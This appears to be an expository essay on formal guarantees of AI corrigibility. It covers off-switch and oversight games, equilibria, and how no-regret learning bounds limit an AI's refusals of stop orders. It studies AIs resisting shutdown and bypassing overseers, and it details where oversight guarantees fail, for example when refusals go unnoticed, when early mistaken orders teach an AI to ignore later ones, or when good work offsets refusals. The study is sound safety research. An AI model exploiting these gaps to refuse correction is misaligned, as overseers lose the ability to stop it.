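# Regret bounds instead of equilibrium claims as guarantees that an AI will accept correction

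## What equilibrium arguments say about an AI that can be switched off

AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nate Soares and colleagues set out the idea in 2015 to address a problem with systems that pick actions by their expected results. Such a system will usually do worse at its goal if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to keep running whatever the goal is, even if nobody programmed it to survive. Stuart Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

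Many formal arguments about corrigibility treat the human and the AI as players in a game and show that the AI accepts correction at an equilibrium, a point where neither player gains by changing behavior alone. These arguments do not show that a system that learns from feedback will ever reach that point. Online learning theory, which studies repeated decisions with feedback after each, offers a different guarantee called a regret bound. A regret bound limits how much worse a learner can do over many rounds than if it had followed some fixed way of behaving, such as always complying, and it holds whether or not the learner's behavior settles.

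In game theory, a game consists of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. It is pure if it always picks the same action in a given situation and mixed if it assigns probabilities to several. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. John Nash proposed the concept in 1950 and showed that every finite game has at least one equilibrium (history recounted in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026). The definition does not specify how players reach an equilibrium, or which one they reach if the game has several.

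### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard model. An AI that could take some action has three options. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. Both players receive the action's value to the human if it happens and zero if it does not. The human knows this value, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it.

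An AI might estimate that an action has a 70% chance of being worth 40 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −60.

| The AI's move | If the action is worth +40 | If the action is worth −60 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +40 | −60 | +10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, and the human never errs | +40 | 0 | +28 |
| Wait, and the human errs one time in ten | +36 | −6 | +23.4 |

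If the human never errs, waiting beats acting by 18, which is the expected loss (0.3 × 60) she prevents by switching the AI off when the action is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the AI gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

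The result depends on a link between the human's use of the switch and the action's worth. Suppose the human pressed the switch at random, letting the action through with probability p regardless of its worth. Waiting would then yield p × 10 on average, which is never more than the 10 from acting at once. An AI that modeled the human this way would have no positive reason to leave the switch alone.

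Stated as an equilibrium, the conclusion is that the AI waits, the human presses the switch only when the action would hurt her, and neither gains by doing anything else. Most claims of this type take the form "in equilibrium the AI defers." But the same game has another Nash equilibrium. Suppose the human's strategy is to press the switch whenever the AI waits. Waiting then brings 0 and acting brings 10, so the AI acts. The human never gets a turn, so she loses nothing by keeping her strategy. Game theorists discard this second equilibrium because a human who did get a turn would have good reason to change her mind. That argument depends on reasoning about moves nobody makes, which a learner that adjusts only to payoffs it has received may never do.

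Human error weakens the incentive to wait, most of all for a confident AI. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) calculate the value of waiting for any belief and any pattern of mistakes, as the expected gain from good actions the human allows minus the expected loss from bad actions she allows by mistake. If the human in the example errs with the same probability e in both cases, waiting is worth 28 − 46e, which beats acting as long as e is below about 39%. If the AI is instead 95% sure that the action is good, with the stakes unchanged, acting is worth 35 and waiting is worth 38 − 41e, so the AI waits only if the human errs less than about 7% of the time. With a human who errs 10% of the time, raising the AI's confidence to 95% is therefore enough to stop it from deferring.

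Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a smoother model, in which the human errs mostly when little is at stake and the AI's belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait is then

Δ = σ² × (average rate at which the human's approval rises with the action's worth) − |μ| × (probability that she overrides the AI's best guess).

The first term is what the AI gains because the overrides are not random. The second is what it would expect to lose if they were. Their example of a case where the second term should outweigh the first is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. A designer can't fix the balance by making the AI as uncertain as possible. In their simulations, the AI produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty, and that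 value fell as they added more.

The game covers a single decision. Over many decisions, a system that keeps learning what people want will tend to become more certain about it. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the system's incentive to wait for the human can then shrink and turn negative.

### When the AI knows things the human does not

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption, and in its model the AI sometimes bypasses even a human who reasons perfectly.

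In the paper's example, a human wants some files deleted. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. Running legacy code has a payoff of +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Running modern code has a payoff of −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the machine, and +5 on version 2.0.

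If the AI always waits, the human's best plan is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an expected payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, for an expected payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well. The gain comes from the case of version 1.0 with legacy code, where the human cannot see what the code is and would have blocked a deletion she wanted.

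The two players share one payoff, so the best pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, since any change by one player that raised the payoff would make a better pair. In the best equilibrium here, the AI therefore acts alone half the time. Garber and colleagues recover the older result as a special case. If the AI's observations add nothing to what the human observes, always waiting is among the best policies. But they also construct games in which giving the human more information, or giving the AI less, makes the AI wait less often under best play.

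### The Oversight Game

Those models assume that the AI computes its best move. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) instead lets both players learn over a long series of decisions. It adds a control layer to an AI whose behavior is fixed. At each step the layer either plays, which means going ahead with the AI's proposed action, or asks, and at the same time the human either trusts or oversees. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the layer asks and she oversees. Otherwise the proposed action goes through. Overman and Bayati left out any power to override the layer when it plays, to isolate the incentive to defer.

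Their central assumption is that the interaction forms a Markov potential game. In a Markov game, the players' choices move them from one state to another, and each player's value is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. It is a potential game if there is a single function Φ of both players' policies such that, whenever one player alone changes policy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as Φ does. The simplest way to get such a game is to give both players the same reward.

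Each player's value then splits into Φ plus a remainder that depends only on the other player's policy. Overman and Bayati add an "ask-burden" assumption, that the human's remainder does not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing. This means she gets no separate benefit from the question itself. The local alignment theorem follows. If the AI switches from ask to play in one state and does not lose by it, then Φ has not fallen. By assumption, the human's remainder has not fallen either, so she does not lose.

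The theorem is about departures from asking that benefit the AI, and it does not imply that the AI asks when it should. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is also close to trivial when the reward is shared, since both players then have the same value by construction. The result therefore depends mostly on its assumptions, which they present as specifications for whoever designs the interface. A designer can choose the reward on which a model trains, but not the preferences of the person who interacts with it.

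A second theorem concerns safety directly. Among all pairs of policies that never execute an unsafe action, take one that needs the least oversight. That pair is an equilibrium, provided the players may only switch to other safe policies. The proviso is easy to pass over, and the game's own numbers show why it is there. In the gridworld experiment an unsafe step into lava costs 50, and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. Consider one state in which the proposed action leads into lava, and leave aside later steps and the small charge for each move:

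| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | −50 | −50.1 |
| **AI asks** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Both players do far better when the AI asks and the human oversees. But it is also an equilibrium for the AI to play and the human to trust, because a player who changes alone loses 0.1 and the step into lava happens anyway. Overman and Bayati also prove that a large enough penalty makes the best joint policy safe, but this does not remove the worse equilibrium. Their proof assumes that every unsafe policy violates safety with at least some fixed probability, so it excludes a randomized policy that goes wrong one time in a million.

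The claim that learning reaches an equilibrium at all relies on *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021). In policy gradient learning, each player repeatedly shifts its policy in the direction that most increases its own value. In a potential game, these shifts together increase the potential function Φ. Since Φ cannot rise forever, learning must at some point reach a place where Φ is nearly flat. Leonardos and colleagues show that such a point is an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own policy.

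That theorem is weaker than "guaranteed to converge" suggests. It shows that at least one of the first T policy pairs is an approximate equilibrium, but that pair need not be the last, and the equilibrium need not be the best one. T grows with 1/ε² and with the fifth power of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor on future rewards. At the gridworld's discount factor of 0.99, the fifth-power term alone is ten billion, while the training run lasted 5,000 iterations. The proof also assumes that policies are stored as tables of probabilities, which the experiments did not use. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021), which Overman and Bayati also cite, does cover the final policies, but only in the limit, for small steps and a different update rule.

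So the evidence for the good results has to come from the experiments. In the gridworld, the underlying AI had learned an efficient route to a goal before Overman and Bayati placed lava across it in three places. The simulated human could recognize danger but knew nothing about the goal, and picked a random safe move when overseeing. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 iterations, while the two players' rates of asking and overseeing fell from around 50% to 28.2%. Each measurement used 50 runs in which both players took their most probable action, so a small remaining probability of playing at the edge of the lava would not have shown up.

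The payoffs in the table explain much of this success. At a lava state, the AI gains by asking if the human oversees there more than one time in 500, and the human gains by overseeing if the AI asks more than one time in 500. Players who start out asking and overseeing about half the time are therefore far from the bad equilibrium. But two players who had long ago stopped checking a corridor, and then met lava in it, could start very close to that equilibrium.

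The larger experiment used 144 tool-use tasks, such as granting party guests access to a smart lock when the user has given no end time. Another language model turned each task into a small graph of states with about two risky decisions, and set the probabilities of harm. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, each with its own trainable add-on weights, played the AI and the "human". Overman and Bayati trained them on 114 tasks and tested them on the other 30. Over ten training runs, the AI asked at an average of 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones. The "human" oversaw the AI at 99.8% of risky states and 2.7% of safe ones.

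This experiment is evidence that two models can learn to coordinate on when to check, though a language model trained on the AI's own reward played the human. The instructions also told the AI to ask when an action was risky or ambiguous, and it already asked at about 85% of risky states when training began. By the end of training, it asked at 97.9% of them in the worst run. At that rate, it would fail to ask on about one in 50 risky decisions.

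Overman and Bayati also tested a version of the gridworld in which overseeing lowered the human's reward ten times as much as asking lowered the AI's. The AI then asked at about 40% of steps, the human oversaw at about 32%, and violations still went to zero. The corresponding theorem gives little support for this result, because it allows the human to lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the AI gains from asking less, where κ bounds the part of the rewards that the players do not share. With κ at 0.5 and γ at 0.99, that loss could reach 200, four times the penalty for stepping into lava.

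### Learning that does not settle

Outside potential games, play may not get even approximately to an equilibrium. Suppose an AI gains by ignoring instructions when nobody is checking, and a human would rather check only when the AI is likely to ignore them. For any pair of fixed actions, one of the two would gain by switching, so the only equilibrium is mixed. In *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) studied follow-the-regularized-leader, a large family of learning rules in which each player favors the actions that have worked best so far, with a penalty for committing too sharply. They prove that under these rules only a strict equilibrium, where every player would lose by any change, can keep nearby behavior close and draw it in. A mixed equilibrium is never strict. Earlier work they review found that in two-player zero-sum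 games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, play circles a fully mixed equilibrium without approaching it, and that when learning proceeds in separate steps, play spirals away and can become chaotic. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) cites numerical studies suggesting that chaos is typical in broader classes of games. Some rules do converge in particular classes of games, and the list is growing. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) proves convergence for one rule in all zero-sum matrix games, although a closely related rule fails on a game with three actions per player. But Biggar and colleagues report that after seven decades of search, nobody knows a rule with efficiently computable steps that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point.

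A strict equilibrium is not necessarily safe. At the lava state, the AI playing and the human trusting is a strict equilibrium, so a learning rule can settle there as firmly as on the AI asking and the human overseeing.

Consider an AI that learns over 1,000,000 rounds, each a decision followed by feedback. In 50 of the rounds a human issues a stop order, and a refusal is a round in which the AI continues anyway. An equilibrium theorem covers those 50 rounds only if the AI has already learned its way to the right equilibrium when the orders come. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews guarantees that do not require this. They hold for any sequence of payoffs, even one picked by an adversary, and they limit how far the AI's total payoff can fall short of that of the best single action in hindsight. What can such a limit guarantee about the 50 stop orders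 if the AI's behavior never converges?

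## How a regret bound limits the number of refusals

What a regret bound can guarantee about 50 stop orders depends on which bound it is. Two standard bounds for the same learning rule give very different answers. Both concern losses, which are payoffs with the sign reversed, on a scale from 0 to 1. In each round t the learner picks an action a_t, and every available action i has a loss ℓ_t(i) in that round. After T rounds, the learner's external regret is

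R_T = [ℓ_1(a_1) + … + ℓ_T(a_T)] − min over i of [ℓ_1(i) + … + ℓ_T(i)].

The subtracted term is the total loss of the best comparator, the fixed action that would have done best on the same sequence of rounds. A learning rule is no-regret if R_T grows more slowly than T on every sequence of losses, so the average regret R_T/T tends to zero. Low regret is a relative standard, so a no-regret learner may still do badly if every fixed action does badly.

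In the running example, the AI has two actions in each round, comply and continue. In the 50 rounds with a stop order, continuing has a loss of 1 and complying has a loss of 0. In the other 999,950 rounds there is no stop order, and both actions have the same loss, say 0. Always complying therefore has a total loss of 0, so the AI's regret against that policy equals the number of times it refuses.

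### The Hedge algorithm

The obvious learning rule, choosing the action with the best record so far, can earn nothing. In Hartline's example, the payoffs of two actions alternate so that the current leader always does badly in the next round, while sticking to either action would have earned about half of the maximum. Every deterministic rule has the same weakness, because an adversary who knows the rule can predict its next action and give that action the low payoff.

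A learner can protect itself by randomizing. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, introduced an algorithm for this called Hedge. Their illustration is a gambler who divides the stake for each horse race among several friends and shifts money toward the friends who have been winning. Elad Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) presents the same rule for a learner that must pick one option at a time:

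1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Pick an action at random, with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.
3. Observe the loss of every action in that round, including the actions not picked.
4. Multiply each action's weight by e^(−η × its loss), and return to step 2.

The number η is the learning rate. At η = 1, an action with a loss of 1 keeps about 37% of its weight, and an action with no loss keeps all of it. In the running example, only the stop orders change the ratio of the two weights. After k stop orders, continuing has e^(−ηk) times the weight of complying, whatever the AI did in those rounds. The AI therefore refuses the next order with probability 1/(1 + e^(ηk)).

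### Two bounds for the same 50 orders

The best-known guarantee for Hedge is that its expected regret is at most √(T ln N / 2), where N is the number of actions. The textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, proves it for a learning rate of √(8 ln N / T). *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents a simpler proof that gives a bound twice as large.

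With a million rounds and two actions, the square-root bound on regret is about 589, or less than 0.0006 per round. An AI that refuses all 50 stop orders has a regret of 50, so the bound does not rule out any of these refusals.

Freund and Schapire prove another bound, which is much better if some comparator has a small total loss. Writing L* for the loss of the best comparator, Hedge's total expected loss is at most

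(ηL* + ln N) / (1 − e^(−η)).

The number of rounds does not appear in this small-loss bound. L* is 0 in the running example, so with η = 1 the bound is ln 2 / (1 − 1/e), or about 1.1. The AI therefore refuses at most 1.1 orders in expectation, and this limit would be the same for 50,000 stop orders in a billion rounds.

The 1.1 comes from a short proof. The two weights add up to 2 at the start, and their sum never falls below 1, because complying has no losses and keeps its weight of 1. If the AI would refuse a given order with probability p, continuing holds a share p of the total weight. The update removes 63.2% of that share, so it multiplies the total by 1 − 0.632p, which is at most e^(−0.632p). Because the total can at most halve, the refusal probabilities over all the orders add up to at most ln 2 / 0.632, or about 1.1.

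The gap between 589 and 1.1 comes partly from a difference in behavior, because the two bounds use different learning rates. For a million rounds, the square-root bound uses a rate of about 0.0024.

| Stop order | Chance of refusal, η = 1 | Chance of refusal, η = 0.0024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 50% |
| 2nd | 26.9% | 49.9% |
| 3rd | 11.9% | 49.9% |
| 5th | 1.8% | 49.8% |
| 10th | 0.01% | 49.5% |
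| 50th | practically 0 | 47.1% |
| Expected refusals in all | 0.96 | 24.3 |

At the lower rate, the AI refuses about half of its stop orders and has barely begun to learn by the time the last one arrives. It is still a no-regret learner, with an average regret of 0.00002 per round.

The low rate protects the learner against sequences in which the evidence keeps changing direction. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that, for large T and N, no rule can improve on the square-root bound over all possible sequences. Their proof uses outcomes that are fair coin flips, so an action's past results don't help predict its next one. If the AI should always follow stop orders, the evidence always favors the same action, and a designer who knows this can choose a higher rate. The higher rate can also be set without knowing T, which the designer of a deployed system rarely knows in advance. Cesa-Bianchi and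 Lugosi give a version of Hedge that also works without knowing T, by lowering its rate as the rounds go by, but its bound is about twice as large.

Even at η = 1, the AI has about a 70% chance of refusing at least one of the 50 orders, although its chance of refusing more than three is only about 0.15%. It has a 50% chance of refusing the first order, when the weights are still equal. Freund and Schapire allow unequal starting weights, and the small-loss bound then has −ln w in place of ln N, where w is the comparator's initial share of the weight. If the designer starts the AI with 99% of the weight on complying, the limit on expected refusals falls from 1.1 to about 0.016. Most of that compliance comes from the designer's initial assumption and very little from learning.

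### When some orders are mistaken

A comparator with no losses is a strong assumption, since people sometimes stop a system they should have left running. Suppose that 10 of the 50 orders are mistaken, so that complying with each of them gives a loss of 1 and continuing gives a loss of 0. Always complying now has a total loss of 10, and always continuing has a total loss of 40. At η = 1, the small-loss bound on the AI's total expected loss rises from 1.1 to 16.9.

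A designer who knows L* in advance can do better with a lower rate. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi derive a rate that keeps expected regret below √(2L* ln N) + ln N. With L* = 10, the rate is about 0.32 and the bound is 4.4, so the total expected loss is at most 14.4.

The AI's regret against always complying is the number of valid orders it refuses minus the number of mistaken orders it refuses, because each time it refuses a mistaken order, it does better than the comparator by 1. Under a regret bound of 4.4, an AI that refused all ten mistaken orders could therefore also refuse 14 valid ones.

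The number of valid orders the AI refuses depends heavily on when the mistaken orders come. If the ten mistaken orders come first, Hedge with η = 1 quickly learns to continue, and it takes about ten valid orders to reverse this. In expectation, the AI refuses about 10.5 valid orders and about nine of the mistaken ones, yet its regret is only about 1.5. If the ten mistaken orders come last, it refuses about one valid order. Anyone who could send ten bad orders early could therefore make the AI ignore about ten valid ones while its regret stayed within the bound.

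A better comparator can remove much of this problem. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi treat the options that Hedge weighs as "experts", which may be strategies of any complexity rather than fixed actions. The designer could therefore add the policy "comply unless the order fails an authentication check". If the check catches all ten mistaken orders and no valid ones, L* is zero again, and the limit with three options is 1.7 expected mistakes instead of 16.9.

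Adding candidate policies raises the bound slowly, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of their number. With 1,000 candidates, one of which never errs, the limit is 10.9. In that case the learner does not have to randomize and can instead follow the majority of the policies that have made no mistake so far. Each of its mistakes eliminates at least half of the remaining policies, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes. Both figures depend on someone having included a policy that never errs.

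### From regret to refusals

The running example is a special case of a more general conversion. Suppose that whenever the AI refuses, it loses at least D more than it would have lost in that round by complying. Suppose also that it never does better than the comparator in any other round. Each refusal then adds at least D to its regret, and nothing subtracts from it, so

expected refusals ≤ (bound on expected regret) / D.

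The second condition excludes offsetting gains, such as the credit the AI earned above for refusing mistaken orders. D is also a fraction of the whole range of losses, so if a refusal causes only a hundredth of the largest possible loss, the limit rises from 1.1 to 110.

D also shrinks if some refusals go unnoticed. Suppose an overseer catches one refusal in ten, at random, and the AI's feedback includes a penalty only for those. The average penalty per refusal is then 0.1, and the limit rises to 11 refusals. If the overseer catches one in 50, the limit is about 55, so the AI could refuse all 50 orders without exceeding it.

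These bounds limit the expected number of refusals, but a designer may want to limit the actual number. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the actual loss over T rounds exceeds the expected loss by no more than √((T/2) ln(1/δ)). For a million rounds and δ = 1%, this margin is about 1,500. It drops to 10.7 if we count only the 50 rounds in which the AI's random choice makes a difference, which is legitimate. The exact figures for the example are far better than that because the chance of refusal falls so fast.

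### Payoffs and feedback

A regret bound does not by itself favor compliance. Suppose the designer measures loss by the AI's progress on its task. A stop order interrupts the task, so complying incurs a loss of 1 and continuing incurs a loss of 0. The comparator "always continue" then has no losses, and the small-loss bound guarantees that the AI *complies* with at most 1.1 orders in expectation. Russell's coffee robot would satisfy this guarantee. For a regret bound to support deference, the designer must choose a loss that counts the harm that refusals do to people and find a way to deliver that loss to the learner.

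Supplying the losses is a problem because Hedge needs the loss of both actions after every round, and an AI that has just shut down at someone's request does not find out what would have happened if it had carried on. A designer could set the loss for refusing in advance, but if complying is always right and the designer knows it, programming the AI to comply would be simpler. A learning rule is more useful when the losses come from human feedback and nobody can specify beforehand which orders the AI should follow, but in those cases the feedback is likely to be incomplete.

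Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. The standard adaptation of Hedge to this setting, called Exp3, divides each observed loss by the probability of the action that produced it. Losses from rarely taken actions therefore count for more, and the estimates are correct on average. The regret bound is larger than Hedge's and grows in proportion to √(TN ln N). *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) notes that this is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. With the constant of 2.63 that Hartline quotes, the bound for the running example is about 3,100.

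The version of Exp3 that Hartline analyzes also explores by choosing completely at random in a small share of rounds. For an AI under human control, this includes refusing some stop orders. At Hartline's recommended setting for a million rounds and two actions, the AI explores in about 1.1% of rounds and would refuse in half of those. Over the 50 orders, that gives about 0.28 expected refusals, however much the AI has already learned. A designer could forbid exploration in rounds with a stop order, but the AI would then need another way to learn how refusing affects its payoff.

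### Bounds on the AI and bounds on the overseer

The human overseer also decides in every round whether to trust the AI, monitor it or stop it, and could use a no-regret rule to do so. Each party's regret bound limits that party's own losses, whether or not the other party learns. Freund and Schapire assume nothing about where the losses come from, and they allow an adversary to choose them after seeing the learner's current probabilities.

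If only the AI learns, the limit of 1.1 refusals therefore holds even if the overseer is erratic or hostile, as long as each refusal still adds 1 to the AI's loss and complying adds nothing. The comparator's loss is computed on the orders the overseer actually gave, although an AI that had always complied might have received different ones.

If only the overseer learns, the guarantee is of a different kind. Suppose that trusting the AI gives the overseer a loss of 1 in any round in which the AI misbehaves and 0 otherwise. Monitoring catches misbehavior in time but gives a loss of 0.01 per round for the effort, and stopping gives a loss of 0.2 per round because work goes undone. Over a million rounds, always monitoring would give a total loss of 10,000 and always stopping would give 200,000. With three actions, the square-root bound on the overseer's regret is 741.

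If an AI misbehaves in 100,000 rounds, an overseer who always trusts it loses 100,000, while one who uses Hedge loses at most 10,741 in expectation, even if the AI never improves. But if the AI misbehaves in only 50 rounds, the best fixed action is to always trust it, for a loss of 50. An overseer who uses Hedge moves toward that action, trusting the AI well over 90% of the time after the first 100,000 rounds, and most of the later misbehavior goes unchecked. Monitoring reduces the total loss only if the AI misbehaves more than once in 100 rounds, so an overseer with no regret can have almost no protection against rare refusals.

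The overseer also gets worse feedback than this calculation assumes. Hedge would need to know after every round whether the AI misbehaved, but an overseer who trusts the AI without checking may never find out.

### The price of total anarchy

Economists and computer scientists ran into the same gap between equilibrium and learning when they studied how much selfish behavior harms the performance of a system such as a road network. In 1999, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed a measure now known as the price of anarchy, which is the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest cost any central plan could achieve. Researchers then proved good bounds on it for many kinds of games, always assuming that the players had reached an equilibrium.

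Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008) questioned that assumption in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*. They pointed out that an equilibrium can be hard to compute and reach, and that a player at a mixed equilibrium has no selfish reason to keep to the exact probabilities it requires. They assumed only that each player has low regret, and called the worst resulting ratio the price of total anarchy. It is never lower than the price of anarchy, because players at a Nash equilibrium have no regret, and in several broad classes of games the two are equal.

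"Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy" gives an example in which k souvenir sellers in Paris each choose a spot for their stand every day. Tourists buy from the first stand they come to, and the aim is for the worst-off seller to sell as much as possible. The price of anarchy compares the best possible outcome with the worst equilibrium, and the price of total anarchy compares it with the worst outcome when every seller has low regret. Both are (2k − 2)/k, which is always less than 2. A seller with low regret also gets at least half of a fair share of the sales, regardless of what the other sellers do.

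Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, explained why the two prices so often agree. Let s be any outcome of a game, and let s* be the outcome with the lowest total cost. Each player would incur some cost if it alone switched from its action in s to its action in s*. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for fixed numbers λ and μ with μ below 1, these costs never add up to more than λ times the total cost of s* plus μ times the total cost of s.

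If s is a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by such a switch. The total cost C(s) is then at most λC(s*) + μC(s), and rearranging gives C(s) ≤ C(s*) × λ/(1 − μ). The argument uses the equilibrium only to establish that no player gains by switching to one particular fixed action. Over many rounds, a no-regret learner satisfies that condition on average, up to its average regret. So the same bound holds for the average cost of no-regret play, with an error that goes to zero as average regret does. In road networks where delays rise linearly with traffic, λ is 5/3 and μ is 1/3, so selfish drivers with no regret create at most 5/2 times the lowest possible total delay.

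The transfer does not work for every game or every measure of the outcome. Blum and colleagues showed that when players choose among n parallel links and the outcome is measured by the load on the busiest link, the price of total anarchy grows at least as fast as √n, exponentially more than the price of anarchy. They also note that in some games a few players who behave arbitrarily can make the outcome arbitrarily bad, even for the players who minimize regret.

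A more basic limitation for human oversight is that no-regret play allows bad equilibria as well as good ones. In the lava state of the Oversight Game, the bad equilibrium, where the AI plays and the human trusts, has a loss of 50 and the good one has a loss of 0.2, so the price of anarchy is 250. Two learners who repeated the bad pair of actions in every round would have zero regret.

In that state, a regret bound can't be converted into a limit on refusals because D is negative. When the human trusts, the AI loses slightly less by going ahead than by asking. The limit of 1.1 refusals in the running example depends on the AI losing 1 each time it refuses, whatever the overseer does in that round.

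## Why a bound on average payoff permits a catastrophic refusal

A regret bound limits the sum of regret over all rounds, but a single round can cause most of the harm. If an AI ignores an order that would have stopped it from deleting a hospital's records, the records are lost even if its average over the other 999,999 rounds is good. The bound can permit such a refusal for several separate reasons, and fixing one may leave the others.

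### The average falls while the total grows

With two actions, Hedge's square-root bound on total regret is 589 for a million rounds and 5,887 for a hundred million. The bound on average regret falls from about 0.0006 to 0.00006 per round, but the total permits ten times as many refusals.

The bound also does not depend on when the losses come. Suppose an AI refuses stop orders number 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and obeys all the others. It refuses six of the first 50 orders and 20 of the first million, so the share of refusals tends to zero, but the refusals never end. Before it refuses order 524,288, it obeys 262,143 orders in a row, and someone looking at that record would expect it to obey the next order too.

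Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, point out that an algorithm with small regret may make the worst possible choice infinitely often. They also show that a learner that sees only the results of its own choices must keep trying both actions if its expected regret is to grow more slowly than the number of rounds in every two-action problem. If it gives up on one action after a limited number of trials, there is some chance that it gave up on the better one, and it then loses a fixed amount in every later round. An AI that learned about stop orders purely in this way would have to keep trying refusal from time to time, forever.

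Dann and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee, which limits the number of bad rounds for every degree of badness at once. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, object that this doesn't limit when the bad rounds happen. If the guarantee allows five catastrophic choices, one of them may come after a billion good rounds. They give the example of a clinical trial, where patients who enroll late should get better treatment than those who enrolled earlier.

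### One refusal can cost more than all the other rounds earn

Hedge's bounds assume losses between 0 and 1, so a designer using another scale must first divide every loss by the largest possible one. Suppose an ordinary round is worth at most 1 unit and a refusal loses 1,000,000 units, as much as the AI could earn in the whole run. After the division, a refusal has a loss of 1 and an ordinary round can change the loss by at most 0.000001. A regret of 589 then corresponds to 589 catastrophic refusals. Even the small-loss bound allows an expected 1.1 refusals, which would lose more than the AI could earn in the whole run.

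The division also means that ordinary work barely affects the AI's regret or what it learns. An AI that did all 999,950 ordinary rounds as badly as possible would add only about 1 to its regret. If it had two ways of doing that work, and one was always better by the full unit, then at the learning rate behind the square-root bound it would choose the better one only 50.06% of the time by the end of the run.

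The designer could instead cap the loss from a refusal at 1 unit. The AI would then learn its ordinary work much faster, but it would have no more reason to avoid a catastrophe than to avoid wasting a round.

A result from control theory shows that a capped loss can be badly misleading. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, 2026) studies a controller that tries to keep a number, the state, close to zero. At each step the state is multiplied by an unknown constant between −Δ and Δ, the controller adds a correction, and an adversary adds a disturbance of at most 1. Ho proves that the best controller can keep the state within 1 + Δ of zero forever, and that no controller can guarantee a smaller bound.

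Ho then takes this controller and adds an occasional deliberate push, each larger than the last. The capped loss is 1 whenever the state strays past a threshold just above 1, however far it strays, and a controller that knew the constant would never let it stray that far. Each push causes at most three such losses. If the pushes come at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, only four occur in the first million steps, and the fifth comes at about step 4.3 billion. Regret then grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps. But the pushes grow without limit, so the state's largest excursion does too.

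Removing the cap, so that the loss is the actual distance from zero, does not solve the problem. Pushes that come at doubling intervals and grow like √t still keep regret to the order of √T, while the worst excursion remains unbounded. Ho also shows that the safest controller can have very high regret under the same loss. For Δ = 1, on one sequence the state stays at 0.5 forever and the controller gets no information it could use to correct the state. Its regret is about 500,000 after a million steps, although it never lets the state exceed 2 on any sequence, so a designer who chose between the two controllers by regret would pick the dangerous one.

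Dividing by the largest loss is also impossible if losses have no limit. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers a learner that may abstain in any round and whose payoffs are unbounded. An algorithm that always acts in the first round, whatever the input, can have infinite expected regret in the worst case. Plaut's example of an irrecoverable error is a deadly crash, which a self-driving car can't make up for by driving more safely afterwards. His algorithm experiments only where an error is guaranteed not to be catastrophic.

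### Good work can pay for refusals

Regret is the AI's total loss minus the comparator's, so what the AI does better offsets what it does worse. Suppose the comparator is an older system that always complies, and the new AI's loss on ordinary work is lower by 0.001 per round. Over a million rounds, this lowers its total loss by 1,000, which is enough to offset 1,000 refusals at a loss of 1 each. In the running example, the AI could refuse all 50 orders and still have a regret of about −950. An advantage of 0.00005 per round would be enough to offset those 50 refusals.

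A regret bound limits refusals only if the comparator matches the AI in ordinary rounds and differs from it only when a stop order arrives. Otherwise, the AI's gains over the comparator in ordinary rounds can offset the loss from a refusal. This assumption is hard to defend for a capable AI, since developers usually replace an old system because the new one does the work better.

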